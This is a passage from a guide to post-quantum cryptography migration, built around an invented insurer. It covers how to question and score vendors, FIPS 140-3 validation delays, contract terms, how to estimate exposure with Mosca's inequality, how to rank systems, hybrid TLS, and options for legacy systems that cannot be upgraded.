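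The December call also gives customers more reason to ask vendors whether stronger settings are available today. The guide treats larger conventional keys as a marginal, short-term improvement. But if P-256 is weak against ordinary computers, as some specialists suspect, the option to switch a product to P-384 without waiting for new software could be very useful.

The guide's preferred answer on hybrids includes a dated plan to drop the conventional half and use PQC alone. The insurer should want vendors to be able to turn the hybrid off, but it should give little extra credit for an early date while the conventional half still protects against a flaw in ML-KEM.

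A company outside Australia also has to adapt the guide slightly. The insurer can ask for the NIST standards instead of the algorithms that the Australian agency has approved.

### Which vendors to ask first

The Australian Signals Directorate advises customers to choose their questions according to the product's risk, how much of the cryptography the vendor controls, how sensitive and long-lived the data is, and how far along the customer's own migration is. It doesn't expect customers to send all 31 questions about every application, which for 240 applications would mean asking for 7,440 answers.

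The insurer can start by grouping applications by supplier, since one reply may cover several products. It can then use its short inventory records to give each system four marks from 0 to 2:

- Harm is 2 if the system holds data that must stay secret for many years, or makes signatures that many other systems trust.
- Exposure is 2 if the system is reachable from the internet and 0 if it is purely internal.
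- Vendor control is 2 if only the vendor can change the cryptography, and 1 if the customer can change it after an update.
- Renewal is 2 if the contract ends within six months and 1 if it ends within eighteen.

The score is harm multiplied by the sum of the other three. The systems and marks below are invented.

| System | Harm | Exposure | Vendor control | Renewal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
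| Hosted exchange for medical reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Load balancer for the claims portal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Hosted payroll | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy-printing software | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Canteen booking service | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by harm keeps trivial systems at the bottom of the list. If the insurer added the four marks instead, the canteen booking service would tie with payroll. The insurer uses the score only to decide which vendors to ask first, and the score does not cover products the insurer has not bought yet. Any planned purchase of equipment that will run for ten years should go to the front of the list.

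### Scoring the replies

Suppose the insurer puts the five main questions to the manufacturer of its load balancer and to a rival whose product it is considering. An answer earns 2 points if it gives specific facts the insurer can check, 1 if it gives some of them and 0 if it gives none. Both companies' replies are invented.

| Question | Rival's reply | Score | Current manufacturer's reply | Score |
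|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a current CBOM? | "We use industry-leading encryption." | 0 | Attaches a CBOM for firmware 7.2, dated November 2026 | 2 |
| Is any cryptography fixed? | "Our platform is crypto-agile." | 0 | Models sold before 2026 have an RSA-3072 key fixed in the boot chip | 2 |
| Can firmware signing change? | "We support Secure Boot." | 1 | Not on those models; a replacement model that checks ML-DSA signatures ships in March 2028 | 2 |
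| Which version, and when? | "We are aligned with NIST's timeline." | 0 | Version 8.0 in June 2027 adds X25519 with ML-KEM-768; version 9.0 in May 2029 adds ML-DSA certificates | 2 |
| Does PQC cost extra? | "Please contact your account manager." | 0 | Included in version 8.0; no decision yet on 9.0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 9 |

The manufacturer's reply scores 9 out of 10 even though it contains bad news. The insurer now knows that no update will give its present load balancer a quantum-resistant root of trust, and it can budget for a replacement. The rival's product may be better, and its salesperson may not have known the answers. The insurer might find out by asking the rival's engineers which key-establishment methods the current version accepts and which version will add ML-KEM.

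The Australian Signals Directorate lists general assurances, deferred dates, proprietary cryptography and PQC treated as a premium feature as common concerns. It says these call for follow-up but don't necessarily mean the risk is unacceptable. It also considers a vendor's willingness to discuss its limitations a sign of maturity.

The insurer can check some claims itself. When version 8.0 arrives, a test connection will show whether it accepts ML-KEM. The PKI Consortium's *PQC Capabilities Matrix (PQCCM)* is a public table of products with separate columns for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the consortium asks vendors to give specific dates for planned features. Vendors supply the information, so a matching entry doesn't prove a claim, but the insurer can ask the vendor about any contradiction.

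### What vendors can supply now

Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, found vendors shipping post-quantum key exchange but lagging on signatures. A vendor that advertises "PQC support" in December 2026 may therefore mean only ML-KEM key exchange, which would still leave certificates and firmware open to forgery.

The makers of security products are hard to assess. Poireault (2026) contacted more than a dozen of them for *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*, an article published in August. Thibaud Ecarot, a PQC engineer at the University of Sherbrooke, told Poireault that IT vendors still have very little incentive to promote quantum-safe products. Gregory Carpenter of the consultancy CW-Pensec accused several large organisations of engaging in "quantum signalling" rather than real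 implementation.

Some of the biggest suppliers have at least set target dates. According to Poireault, Cloudflare and Microsoft have the same 2029 target as Google, and Apple, AWS, IBM and Meta have begun adding NIST's algorithms to their products. The insurer cannot infer a release date for the particular service it uses from a company-wide target.

#### CISA's product categories

On 23 January 2026, CISA (2026) released a list of product categories that use post-quantum cryptography (PQC) standards or are moving towards them, including cloud services, web software and endpoint security. The Quantum Insider's *CISA Issues Federal Buying Guidance for Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that CISA separated the categories where PQC is already widely available from those still in transition, which include routers, firewalls and identity-management systems. MeriTalk reported that CISA wants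 organisations, especially federal agencies, to buy only PQC-capable products in the categories where PQC is widely available.

CISA's list helps the insurer decide how hard to press a vendor for a plan. A web-server vendor with no plan for ML-KEM is behind its competitors, while a firewall manufacturer without one may be typical. But CISA listed categories rather than products, so the insurer still has to ask about the model it owns. Support for ML-DSA was much rarer than support for ML-KEM, even in categories where CISA considered PQC widely available. CISA planned to update the list regularly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Releases List of Post-Quantum Cryptography Product Categories*.

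### FIPS 140-3 validation and its queue

Some customers can't use a new algorithm as soon as a vendor ships it. US federal agencies need cryptographic modules that NIST has validated against the FIPS 140-3 standard. A module is the software library or device that performs the cryptography, and one module may serve many products.

AWS also lists HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, among the frameworks that may require organisations to use validated modules, and the insurer could be one of those organisations. AWS sells services built on such modules, so the insurer should ask its own lawyers, rather than rely on AWS, whether the law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires validation. If none does, it can use ML-KEM without waiting for validation.

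Validation has two main stages. First, the vendor's implementation of each algorithm must pass automated tests to earn an algorithm certificate. SafeLogic's *Implementing PQC (Post-Quantum Cryptography) in FIPS 140-3 Modules* explains that vendors need this certificate before they can submit the module. Second, an independent laboratory tests the whole module and sends its report to NIST. NIST's reviewers may raise several rounds of comments before issuing a module certificate.

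A vendor can mention a CAVP algorithm certificate in a way that sounds like a module certificate. For example, wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt is quantum safe and has a FIPS 140-3 CAVP cert* describes implementations that are only ready to begin validation. The insurer should ask for the module certificate's number, the exact version it covers and whether it includes ML-KEM, ML-DSA or both.

#### How many modules have passed

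Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute wrote on 2 December that only 16 PQC implementations had FIPS 140-3 certification as of September, a figure he took from a consultancy. Hurst published a newer count the next day, based on a collection of the public validation records. Of 854 records, 23 (2.7%) covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen of these were for software and six were for hardware security modules, which are specialised devices that store and use keys.

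The two counts may follow different rules, so the increase from 16 to 23 doesn't necessarily mean that NIST validated seven more in the autumn. Either way, buyers have few options, and a buyer who needs both algorithms on a particular operating system will have fewer than 23.

OpenSSL shows how long the process can take. Version 3.5 added ML-KEM and ML-DSA in April 2025, and the module certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026. Hurst adds that vendors must still package the validated version and qualify it for the environments they support. If an operating-system supplier takes six months to do this, an application vendor takes another six, and the insurer spends three on testing, the application's customers will get validated ML-KEM in February 2028.

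#### Whether the queue is moving

The wait for NIST to start reviewing a module now looks shorter than the nearly two years that ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reported in July 2025. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), as updated on 30 November, includes 172 named modules and nine unnamed ones. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had reached that stage since 28 October, and the other four, all storage drives from SK hynix companies, had been there since 2025.

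The whole list is also shorter, with 181 entries in November compared with the 244 that sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded on 24 July. NIST may be working faster, but vendors may also have withdrawn modules or submitted fewer. Dalton's view that the process showed no sign of speeding up is therefore open to doubt, though a shorter list doesn't mean that many post-quantum modules have been validated yet.

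Delays also happen after the review begins. On 30 November, 52 of the named modules were waiting for a laboratory to respond to comments, and 13 for somebody to resubmit them. One series of routers had been waiting for its laboratory since January. If a vendor blames the government for a delay, the insurer can look up the module and see whether NIST or the laboratory has to act next.

SafeLogic's post-quantum module is one example of the wait for a certificate. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the module had reached NIST on 19 May. By 18 November it was at the stage where NIST's reviewers resolve comments, and it still had no certificate at the end of November.

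Certification rules can also delay hardware. Cisco has described having to choose between devices that meet current certification requirements and devices with quantum-resistant secure boot, which it might not be able to sell to some customers until the requirements change. The R Street Institute's *The Certification Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the US government is slowing its own migration this way.

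Buyers who need validation are less able to wait than they were in the summer, because certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to "historical" status on 21 September 2026. According to the Secure Controls Framework, this doesn't make those modules insecure, but NIST no longer treats their validation as active for new purchases.

### Contracts, renewals and joint pressure

A vendor's answer is only a statement of intent until it is in a contract. CISA's *Prepare for a New Cryptographic Standard to Protect Against Future Quantum-Based Threats* (2022) already recommended purchasing policies for post-quantum cryptography that include setting new service levels and surveying vendors.

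The insurer could ask each important vendor to agree to:

- supply a current CBOM with every major release
- deliver post-quantum key establishment and signatures by separate dates, in named versions
- include both in the standard licence
- give 90 days' notice before removing an older method
- confirm within five working days whether a product uses any algorithm the insurer names
- obtain matching commitments from its own suppliers
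- let the insurer leave without penalty if the vendor misses a date

The five-day answer would be useful if the agencies disclose which algorithm is weak, because hundreds of customers will then be writing to the same vendors. The right to leave helps less when a system is hard to replace. If replacing a claims system takes three years, its vendor knows that the insurer can't leave quickly.

Customers have the most influence just before they renew. The load balancer's support contract is due for renewal in January 2027, and a three-year term would end in January 2030. If the manufacturer still doesn't support ML-KEM by then, the insurer will have about eleven months to buy and install a replacement before the end of 2030. A five-year renewal without these clauses would run past that deadline. The insurer should send its questions several months before each renewal and accept a short extension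 of the current contract if the answers are late.

Large buyers are already putting some pressure on vendors. Forrester's *Use The New Executive Order As A Canary For Enterprise PQC Migration* explains that the June executive order gives the government 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a purchasing rule. The rule would require covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. France's cyber security agency told Poireault that from 2027 it will stop vetting products without quantum-safe encryption. The policy affects about 90 products and services the agency has qualified. Vendors who sell to these governments have to do the work anyway, so the insurer can ask for the same version at the same price.

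Smaller customers usually have to accept a large cloud provider's standard terms, but they may get further by asking together. According to IDC (2026), companies are adding their own post-quantum questions to vendor-risk questionnaires because the questionnaire software doesn't include them. If every insurer words the questions differently, a vendor has to write a new reply each time. A trade association or user group could send the Australian list once and share the answers. Its members should still decide separately whom to buy from, since an agreed boycott could break competition law.

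### When no usable answer comes

If a vendor refuses to answer, the insurer can still gather some evidence by testing the product's connections, reading its manuals, asking other customers and looking for a module certificate, which comes with a public document listing the approved algorithms. Anything it can't establish should go into the inventory as "unknown", with the date of the request and the name of whoever refused.

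If the vendor has closed, another company may have bought its products and taken over support. Some contracts provide for escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it to customers if the vendor fails. The insurer can use that code to fix software on its own servers if someone can still build it. The code may not be enough to fix an appliance, because the device will reject new firmware unless the insurer also has the manufacturer's private signing key. Without that key, the insurer can only isolate the appliance or replace it.

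More often, the vendor is willing to help but depends on other suppliers. The payroll provider may rent its servers from a cloud company, keep its keys in another firm's hardware security modules and send payslips through a third firm's email service. If the cloud company offers ML-KEM in 2027 but the security modules won't support it until 2029, the provider can secure its website two years before it can protect its stored keys. The insurer should ask when each part will support post-quantum cryptography and who supplies it. If several vendors name the same supplier, the insurer and those vendors can ask that supplier together.

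## Choosing what to migrate first when the inventory is incomplete

The insurer has to start migrating before it has finished searching and before all its vendors have replied. It can still rank systems sensibly if it can roughly estimate how long their data must stay secret, how long each migration will take and when somebody might break the encryption.

### Mosca's inequality

These three numbers are the X, Y and Z of Mosca's theorem, named after Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must migrate before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data needs long-term secrecy. Data is at risk if:

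X + Y > Z

Suppose the insurer collects health records from people applying for cover and must keep them secret for 10 years, half as long as its medical claims. Migration takes 4 years and the break comes in 9. A record sent just before the migration finishes, in year 4, must stay secret until year 14. An attacker who recorded it can read it from year 9, which leaves 5 years of exposure:

10 + 4 − 9 = 5

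Those 5 years are the worst case. A record sent today must stay secret only until year 10, so it would be exposed for one year. Each year of delay adds another year's worth of exposed records, and the newest records are exposed the longest.

Session data, such as which pages a customer viewed, needs to stay secret for only 1 year. The table shows what happens to both if the break comes earlier.

| Data | X | Y | Break in 9 years | Break in 5 years |
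|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 10 | 4 | 5 years exposed | 9 years exposed |
| Session data | 1 | 4 | Safe, with 4 years to spare | Safe, with nothing to spare |

If the break comes in 5 years, the session data only just passes. If the migration overran by six months, an attacker could read some of that data while it still needed to be secret. If the migration takes longer than the time until the break (Y > Z), even data that must stay secret for only a day is at risk.

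Y can differ between systems, and *The Road to Post-Quantum Readiness Part 2 of 2*, published by the security firm NVISO on 1 July 2026, recommends estimating it separately for each important one. The manufacturer of the insurer's load balancer has promised ML-KEM in June 2027. If the insurer installs that version by September, Y for the portal's key establishment is nine months instead of four years. If the break comes in 9 years, the worst exposure for health records sent through the portal falls from 5 years to 1.75.

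John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that companies should look at the algorithms they used in the past and at earlier incidents involving encrypted data. If a thief took an encrypted backup from the insurer in 2022, the insurer can't make that copy safer, but it can find out what was in it and change any passwords that still work.

### Signatures and equipment with a long life

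Most signatures don't protect a secret, so X is the wrong number for ranking them. The insurer should instead rank them by how long somebody will rely on each signature and whether it can replace each key before someone breaks it.

Suppose an enterprise buys network switches at the start of 2027 and plans to use them for 15 years. Their root of trust checks firmware with an RSA key that nobody can change. If attackers can break RSA nine years after the purchase, they could sign malicious firmware that the switches would accept for their last six years. The switches would be exposed for ten years if attackers can break RSA after five.

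The only fix is to replace the switches, so a faster migration programme would not help. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs told gHale that most organisations haven't budgeted to replace such devices, which include laptops, routers and badge readers. If a quantum-resistant model is only a year away, the insurer might keep its old switches until then or take a short lease on new ones.

Documents are easier to protect after signing. If the insurer signs a 30-year contract with an RSA key in 2027, it can later add a timestamp signed with ML-DSA to prove that the contract existed before anyone could forge the original signature. It has to add the timestamp before RSA is broken, so it needs to know where its long-term contracts are.

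Certificates expire much sooner, but replacing them does not complete the migration. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable trust anchor remains. If the insurer issues new ML-DSA certificates while its applications still trust the old RSA certificate authority, an attacker who can break RSA can forge a certificate from the old authority. For signatures, Y therefore runs until the last application stops trusting the old authority's key.

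### When the encryption might break

Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 experts when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The experts' average estimate was a 28–49% chance within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic reading of the same answers, because the experts chose from broad bands such as 30% to 70%.

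The report, dated 9 March 2026, is already somewhat out of date. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, notes that the survey closed before several papers greatly reduced the estimated size of the machine needed. The optimistic ten-year figure had risen from 34% to 49% in a year, but with only 26 respondents it is hard to tell a real change of opinion from noise. None of them was based in China. Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy and promotes a different way of tracking progress, but these criticisms do not depend on it.

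Other estimates are earlier. According to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in April that hardware experts now expect a code-breaking machine by around 2029. In May, Project Eleven, a quantum-security vendor, published a baseline scenario that puts the break in 2033.

The quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 looks much smaller than it did a few years ago. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces the estimates from about 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to fewer than 100,000 in one 2026 design and as few as 10,000 in another. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimated that 22,593 cat qubits could do it in 3.14 days. These designs use different hardware, and some save qubits by running for much longer, including one that needs 13,436 qubits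 but takes 177 days.

Building such a machine may be harder than these numbers suggest. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that a well-known estimate of about a million qubits assumes a chip with no defective qubits. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 using error rates measured on superconducting hardware. The median was about 4.6 times the conventional estimate, and the top of the 90% interval was about forty times the bottom. The insurer can't work out a date from a qubit count this uncertain.

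Quantum computers will probably break elliptic curves before RSA. David Shaw of the analyst firm GQI argues that recent work makes 256-bit curves vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048, and Ivezic estimates that breaking them takes roughly half as many physical qubits. The insurer's portal uses 256-bit curves for key establishment, so a date taken from a survey about RSA-2048 is probably too late for the portal.

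#### What the undisclosed discoveries change

All these estimates predate the December call and cover only quantum computers, although the usual definition of Z also includes any other advance that would break the encryption. If Valsorda is right that ordinary computers can attack 256-bit curves, Z for P-256 could already be close to zero for an attacker who knows the method and has the resources to run it. Z for RSA might not have changed. The insurer should therefore use a separate Z for each algorithm.

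A second possible cause of a break can only move the expected date earlier. Suppose the insurer accepts the experts' 28% chance of a quantum break within 10 years and guesses a 20% chance of a practical attack that runs on ordinary computers. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.72 × 0.80), or about 42%. Starting from the experts' 49%, it is about 59%. The 20% is invented, and nobody outside the briefings has a good basis for a better number.

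The insurer can try several values of Z instead of arguing about one. If Z is 2, the health records are exposed for 12 years and the session data for 3. Everything then fails the test, so the test can't help set an order. But whether Z is 2 or 9, finishing a migration one year sooner cuts the worst exposure by one year, as long as the data remains exposed. The insurer can therefore compare systems by the harm a leak would cause and the work needed to prevent it, even if its managers never agree on a date.

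### Ranking systems with gaps in their records

NVISO would start with sensitive data that must stay secret for a long time, systems that outsiders can reach, and critical trust anchors. Systems that rely on a 256-bit curve alone are also worth prioritizing, since those curves are under the most suspicion. So are systems where the chance to fix the problem will soon pass, such as equipment with a fixed key that a company is about to buy.

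The table applies these criteria to five invented systems.

| Order | System | Reason | Missing information | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network switches planned for 2027 | Their fixed key must be trustworthy for 15 years | Whether a quantum-resistant model exists | Hold the order until the supplier answers |
| 2 | Claims portal, key establishment | Medical claims cross the internet and need 20 years of secrecy | None that affects the order | Prepare to install the June firmware |
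| 3 | Nightly transfer of claims to an archive | The data needs 20 years of secrecy and crosses a rented line | The algorithm | Spend a day finding out |
| 4 | Internal certificate authority | Dozens of applications trust it | Which applications those are | Start listing them |
| 5 | Staff noticeboard | It holds little sensitive data and only staff can reach it | The algorithm | Leave it for now |

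The switches come first because the insurer can hold the order with one email, but only until the purchase is complete. The certificate authority is fourth only because the insurer can't safely change it yet. Finding the applications that trust it may take longer than any other job in the table, so that search should start immediately.

An unknown is worth investigating first when the answer could change the migration order. The archive transfer and the noticeboard have the same gap in their records, but only the archive transfer is worth a day's work. If it uses AES with a key that staff installed by hand, the insurer can move it down the list. If it uses P-256, it may need to move above the portal. The noticeboard would stay at the bottom whichever it uses.

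If the insurer treated every unidentified public-key algorithm as vulnerable, a hundred unexamined vendor systems would get the same priority as the claims portal. It should therefore rank the systems by the harm a leak or forgery would cause. The people who use a system can usually judge that without knowing anything about its cryptography.

Cryptography work also competes with other security work for staff. Valsorda wants the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA to come before all other cryptography work, but accepts that flaws that let an attacker run programs on a server might matter more. The insurer should not take staff off urgently patching such a flaw to replace a certificate.

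### A full inventory first, or the largest exposures first

The best argument for completing the inventory before changing anything is that some of the most important systems may be missing from the insurer's list. Changes can also break connections nobody knew about, such as one from a repair shop's upload program. The NSA's advisory and Strand's advice to large technology companies both put the inventory first.

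NVISO argues that this sequence is often too slow, because a company could finish its inventory and find that its most sensitive systems had been exposed the whole time. It recommends inventorying the highest-risk systems and starting work on the worst problems immediately, while building a full inventory in parallel. It adds that early results help keep managers' support and funding. *Ready for Quantum* (2024), a guide updated in March 2026, says security teams will never have a complete cryptographic inventory.

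Nobody appears to have compared companies that used the two approaches, so the evidence is indirect. NVISO cites Ivezic's observation that migration programmes often stall within 6 to 12 months. But the explanation given is that companies mistake the work for a simple technology upgrade, which could happen with either approach.

The tests of discovery tools are better evidence. One scanner missed about a third of the uses it should have caught, so a company that waits for a complete list may never get one. The same result is a reason not to trust a list of "highest-risk systems" that nobody has checked.

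Waiting for a full inventory would delay some fixes more than others. Three people would need about ten months to complete the insurer's inventory, finishing in October 2027. If the insurer waited until then to install the load balancer's new firmware, and installation took three months, it would finish in January 2028 instead of September 2027, and an attacker could record four more months of medical claims. A setting that the insurer could change this week would be delayed by the full ten months.

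NVISO still wants a full inventory, and the NSA does not tell operators to finish the first step on its list before starting the second, so the two sides really disagree about which changes have to wait. NVISO has the better case when a change adds a new method and leaves the old one working, since a client missing from the inventory can keep using the old method. The case for completing the inventory first is stronger when a change removes something, such as an old certificate authority, because any unlisted application that depends on it will stop working.

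Either way, the insurer should finish its three and a half weeks of short records before ranking anything. *Ready for Quantum* suggests a similar exercise of two to four weeks, covering the 20 most important systems and the five to ten vendors most likely to delay the migration.

### Changes that can start now

**Hybrid key exchange on public-facing TLS** is the most useful early change. Administrators configure the server to enable and prefer the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, while older clients continue to use elliptic curves. In *AI and encryption* (2026), Pete Membrey of ExpressVPN, which sells encrypted connections, argued two days after the December call that companies should switch now without relying on the new encryption alone. The NSA's advisory also allows hybrids, which Valsorda reads as a sign of urgency because the agency had previously discouraged them.

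This change can fail without anybody noticing. If the load balancer still gives plain X25519 priority, the new setting has no effect. Even when the change works, the connections still using the old method may be the most sensitive. Suppose 80% of the portal's connections use the hybrid after the change, but the hospitals' upload software does not. The insurer would have protected most of its logins but few of its medical reports. It should check which clients still use elliptic curves alone, as well as how many.

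The insurer could get ML-KEM before June by routing customers through a content delivery network, a service that receives web traffic on a company's behalf, but this could leave a different gap. The browser's connection to that network would use the hybrid, while the network's connection to the insurer's load balancer would still use X25519. NVISO warns about this gap. A test from outside would detect ML-KEM but miss the second connection, where an attacker could still record the claims.

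Larger messages can also cause trouble. An X25519 public value takes 32 bytes and an ML-KEM-768 public key takes 1,184, so the client's first message may no longer fit in one network packet. *Ready for Quantum* warns that this can break devices that inspect traffic along the way. Browsers that support the hybrid already send the longer message, so the insurer would probably have noticed problems with them. The insurer's own programs that connect to banks and hospitals are a bigger risk, because they will start sending longer messages through other companies' old firewalls. Staff should switch these programs over one partner at a time.

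Hybrid key exchange protects recorded traffic, but an attacker who can forge the portal's certificate could still pose as the portal during a live connection and read whatever the customer sends.

**Remote administration** is another good candidate, because the insurer usually controls both ends of the connection. Valsorda recommends updating OpenSSH to version 10.6 and moving to login keys that combine ML-DSA with an elliptic curve. Adding the new keys is fairly safe, but the servers will still accept the old keys until somebody removes them, which could lock out a backup job missing from the inventory.

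Switching from P-256 to P-384 is a possible stopgap where a product doesn't support ML-KEM yet. If the insurer turns P-256 off, clients that support only that curve won't be able to connect, so the insurer needs to check recorded handshakes for such clients first.

**Practising certificate replacement** prepares the insurer to replace every P-256 certificate within days, which it might have to do once somebody publishes the details. It could start by renewing the claims portal's certificate early and timing the work. If a partner's software accepts only one particular certificate, a practice called pinning, it will reject the replacement. The insurer should therefore warn its partners before the first attempt and keep the old certificate ready to restore.

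## Handling legacy systems that cannot be upgraded

Some of the insurer's systems will never run ML-KEM or ML-DSA, however high they rank. The last step in the NSA's advisory is to triage these systems, which means deciding whether to work around the old cryptography, replace the system or accept the risk. That decision depends on why the system can't be upgraded.

### What stops the change

The insurer's payment program (an invented example, like the other systems in this section) has run on a mainframe since 2006. It signs each payment instruction before sending it to a bank. P-256 is hard-coded, so administrators can't choose another algorithm in the settings. The contractor that wrote the program has gone out of business, and nobody kept the source code. With the source, a developer might change the algorithm call in an afternoon, but would still need a signing library that offers ML-DSA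 and runs on that mainframe. The supplier of the current library stopped supporting it years ago.

In *What the Dept. of War's PQC Push Reveals about Cryptographic Debt*, Coclin (2026) also describes programs with keys written into their code. A company can't even replace one P-256 key with another in these programs without a new version.

A small device, such as a card terminal in one of the insurer's branches, may have little free memory for longer keys. It may also lack a good source of the fresh random data that ML-DSA normally mixes into each signature. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* permits signing without fresh randomness but warns against it where attackers could take physical measurements of the device or disturb it, unless other safeguards prevent this. Card terminals are exposed to such attacks because strangers handle them all day.

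A safety certificate may prevent a company from upgrading an industrial controller. Suppose a factory that the insurer covers has a controller that stops a press when somebody reaches into it. The certificate applies to one exact version of the firmware, so a new TLS library would void it even if the safety logic stayed the same. The hardware may also be very old. *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems* (McNamara, 2026) describes modern software running in systems that companies installed 30 years ago.

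The insurer's door-badge readers have a fixed root of trust, so the manufacturer can write new firmware for them but can't change how the readers verify it.

The best figures on how common such devices are come from hospitals. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, October 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout of more than 2.5 million devices at over 50 healthcare organisations. Only 6% of connected medical devices and 16% of medical operational technology had remote-login (SSH) software capable of supporting PQC, compared with 50% of ordinary IT equipment. The headline claims more than Forescout measured, since a firmware update might give a device with old SSH software a newer version. Conversely, a device with new SSH software could still have an RSA key fixed in its boot chip.

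### Why the new keys and signatures don't fit

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* and its signature standard give the sizes of the new keys and messages.

| Item | Elliptic curves | Post-quantum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's public key for key establishment | 32 bytes (X25519) | 1,184 bytes (ML-KEM-768) | 37 times |
| Server's reply | 32 bytes (X25519) | 1,088 bytes (ML-KEM-768) | 34 times |
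| Signature | About 64 bytes (P-256) | 3,309 bytes (ML-DSA-65) | 52 times |
| Public key for checking signatures | About 64 bytes (P-256) | 1,952 bytes (ML-DSA-65) | 30 times |

Smaller versions exist, but they don't help much. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and the smallest ML-KEM public key is 800.

#### A payment record that breaks

Each of the insurer's payment records is 400 bytes long. The first 336 bytes hold the account, amount and date, and the last 64 hold the P-256 signature. The bank's program reads the file 400 bytes at a time.

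If the insurer puts an ML-DSA-65 signature in the first record, the bank's program reads the payment details and the first 64 bytes of the signature, leaving 3,245 bytes unread. It treats the next 3,200 bytes as eight more payments. The remaining 45 bytes push every later record out of position, so the program misreads the rest of the file. Cutting the signature to 64 bytes doesn't work either, because NIST requires ML-DSA software to reject any signature of the wrong length.

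The insurer and the bank could avoid changing the record by signing the whole file once and sending that signature separately. For 50,000 payments, this adds 3,309 bytes, while signing every record would add about 165 megabytes. But if the bank takes one payment out of the file, that payment has no signature of its own to prove who sent it.

Another solution is a message authentication code, a short value that both sides calculate from the record and a shared secret key. A code based on SHA-256 takes 32 bytes, so it fits the existing field, and no known quantum attack threatens it in practice. But the bank could have produced the code itself, so the code wouldn't settle a dispute about whether the insurer ordered a payment. Both sides would still have to change their programs, or put another program in front of them to swap the signature for the code.

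#### A certificate chain that breaks

In TLS, a server usually sends two certificates, its own and the issuing authority's. The public keys and signatures in the two certificates take up about 256 bytes in total with P-256 and 10,522 bytes with ML-DSA-65. If the insurer's card terminal reserves 4,096 bytes for the whole chain, the ML-DSA-65 chain can't fit.

A badly written program might write past the end of the reserved memory and crash instead of refusing the connection, as a well-written one would. A contributor to *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello*, a mailing-list discussion from October 2023, recalled Ironport equipment that crashed when newer versions of TLS made the client's first message longer.

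Some servers fail even when they have plenty of memory, because they read from the network once and assume that they have the client's entire first message. When ML-KEM makes that message too large for one packet, they read only part of it and close the connection. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility*, found that 0.02% of the web servers tested consistently failed this way but always worked when the message fitted in one packet. The rate is probably higher among old machines that cannot be upgraded.

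Modern servers will mostly just be slower. The two ML-DSA-65 certificates, the server's signature on the session and its hybrid key-establishment reply total 14,951 bytes, excluding names and dates. According to Red Sift's *post quantum networking performance*, a server can normally send about 14.5 kilobytes before waiting for an answer, so the connection would need one more round trip.

### Eight options

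| Option | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The connections and signatures that the new version covers | Anything the patch leaves out, such as a boot key | Mostly testing | It breaks a partner's old software |
| Rebuild | Everything the new program sends or signs | Signatures from the old program | Months or years of staff time | The new program omits a rule that nobody wrote down |
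| Post-quantum gateway | Traffic between the gateway and the outside | The last stretch to the old system; stored files and signatures | Equipment and people to run it | Traffic bypasses it, or it stops working and cuts off the old system |
| Isolate | The system against attackers elsewhere on the network | Every connection that the firewall still allows | Network changes and slower maintenance | Somebody opens a temporary connection and forgets it |
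| Larger classical keys | Data and signatures against attacks that work only on smaller keys | Everything, once a large quantum computer exists | New certificates now and again later | Old software rejects the larger key |
| Replace | New traffic and signatures, if the new system supports PQC throughout | The old system until staff switch it off | Usually the highest | The project runs late |
| Retire | All future use | Archives and backups | Moving the data and users elsewhere | Another system turns out to depend on it |
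| Accept the risk in writing | Nothing | Everything | Little, unless an attack succeeds | Nobody reviews the decision |

A patch is the best choice whenever a vendor offers one. Rebuilding the payment program would take much longer, because after 20 years of fixes it probably contains rules that exist nowhere else. AI coding agents should make rewriting cheaper, but the insurer still has to show that the new program pays the same people the same amounts. It could run both programs side by side through a month-end and a year-end and compare every payment before switching.

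### What a gateway leaves unprotected

A gateway is a machine that uses PQC on behalf of a system that can't. The insurer could put one next to the mainframe. The payment program would connect to the gateway with its old version of TLS. The gateway would then decrypt the file and send it to the bank over a new connection that uses ML-KEM. Someone recording traffic between the insurer and the bank could no longer read the payments by breaking P-256.

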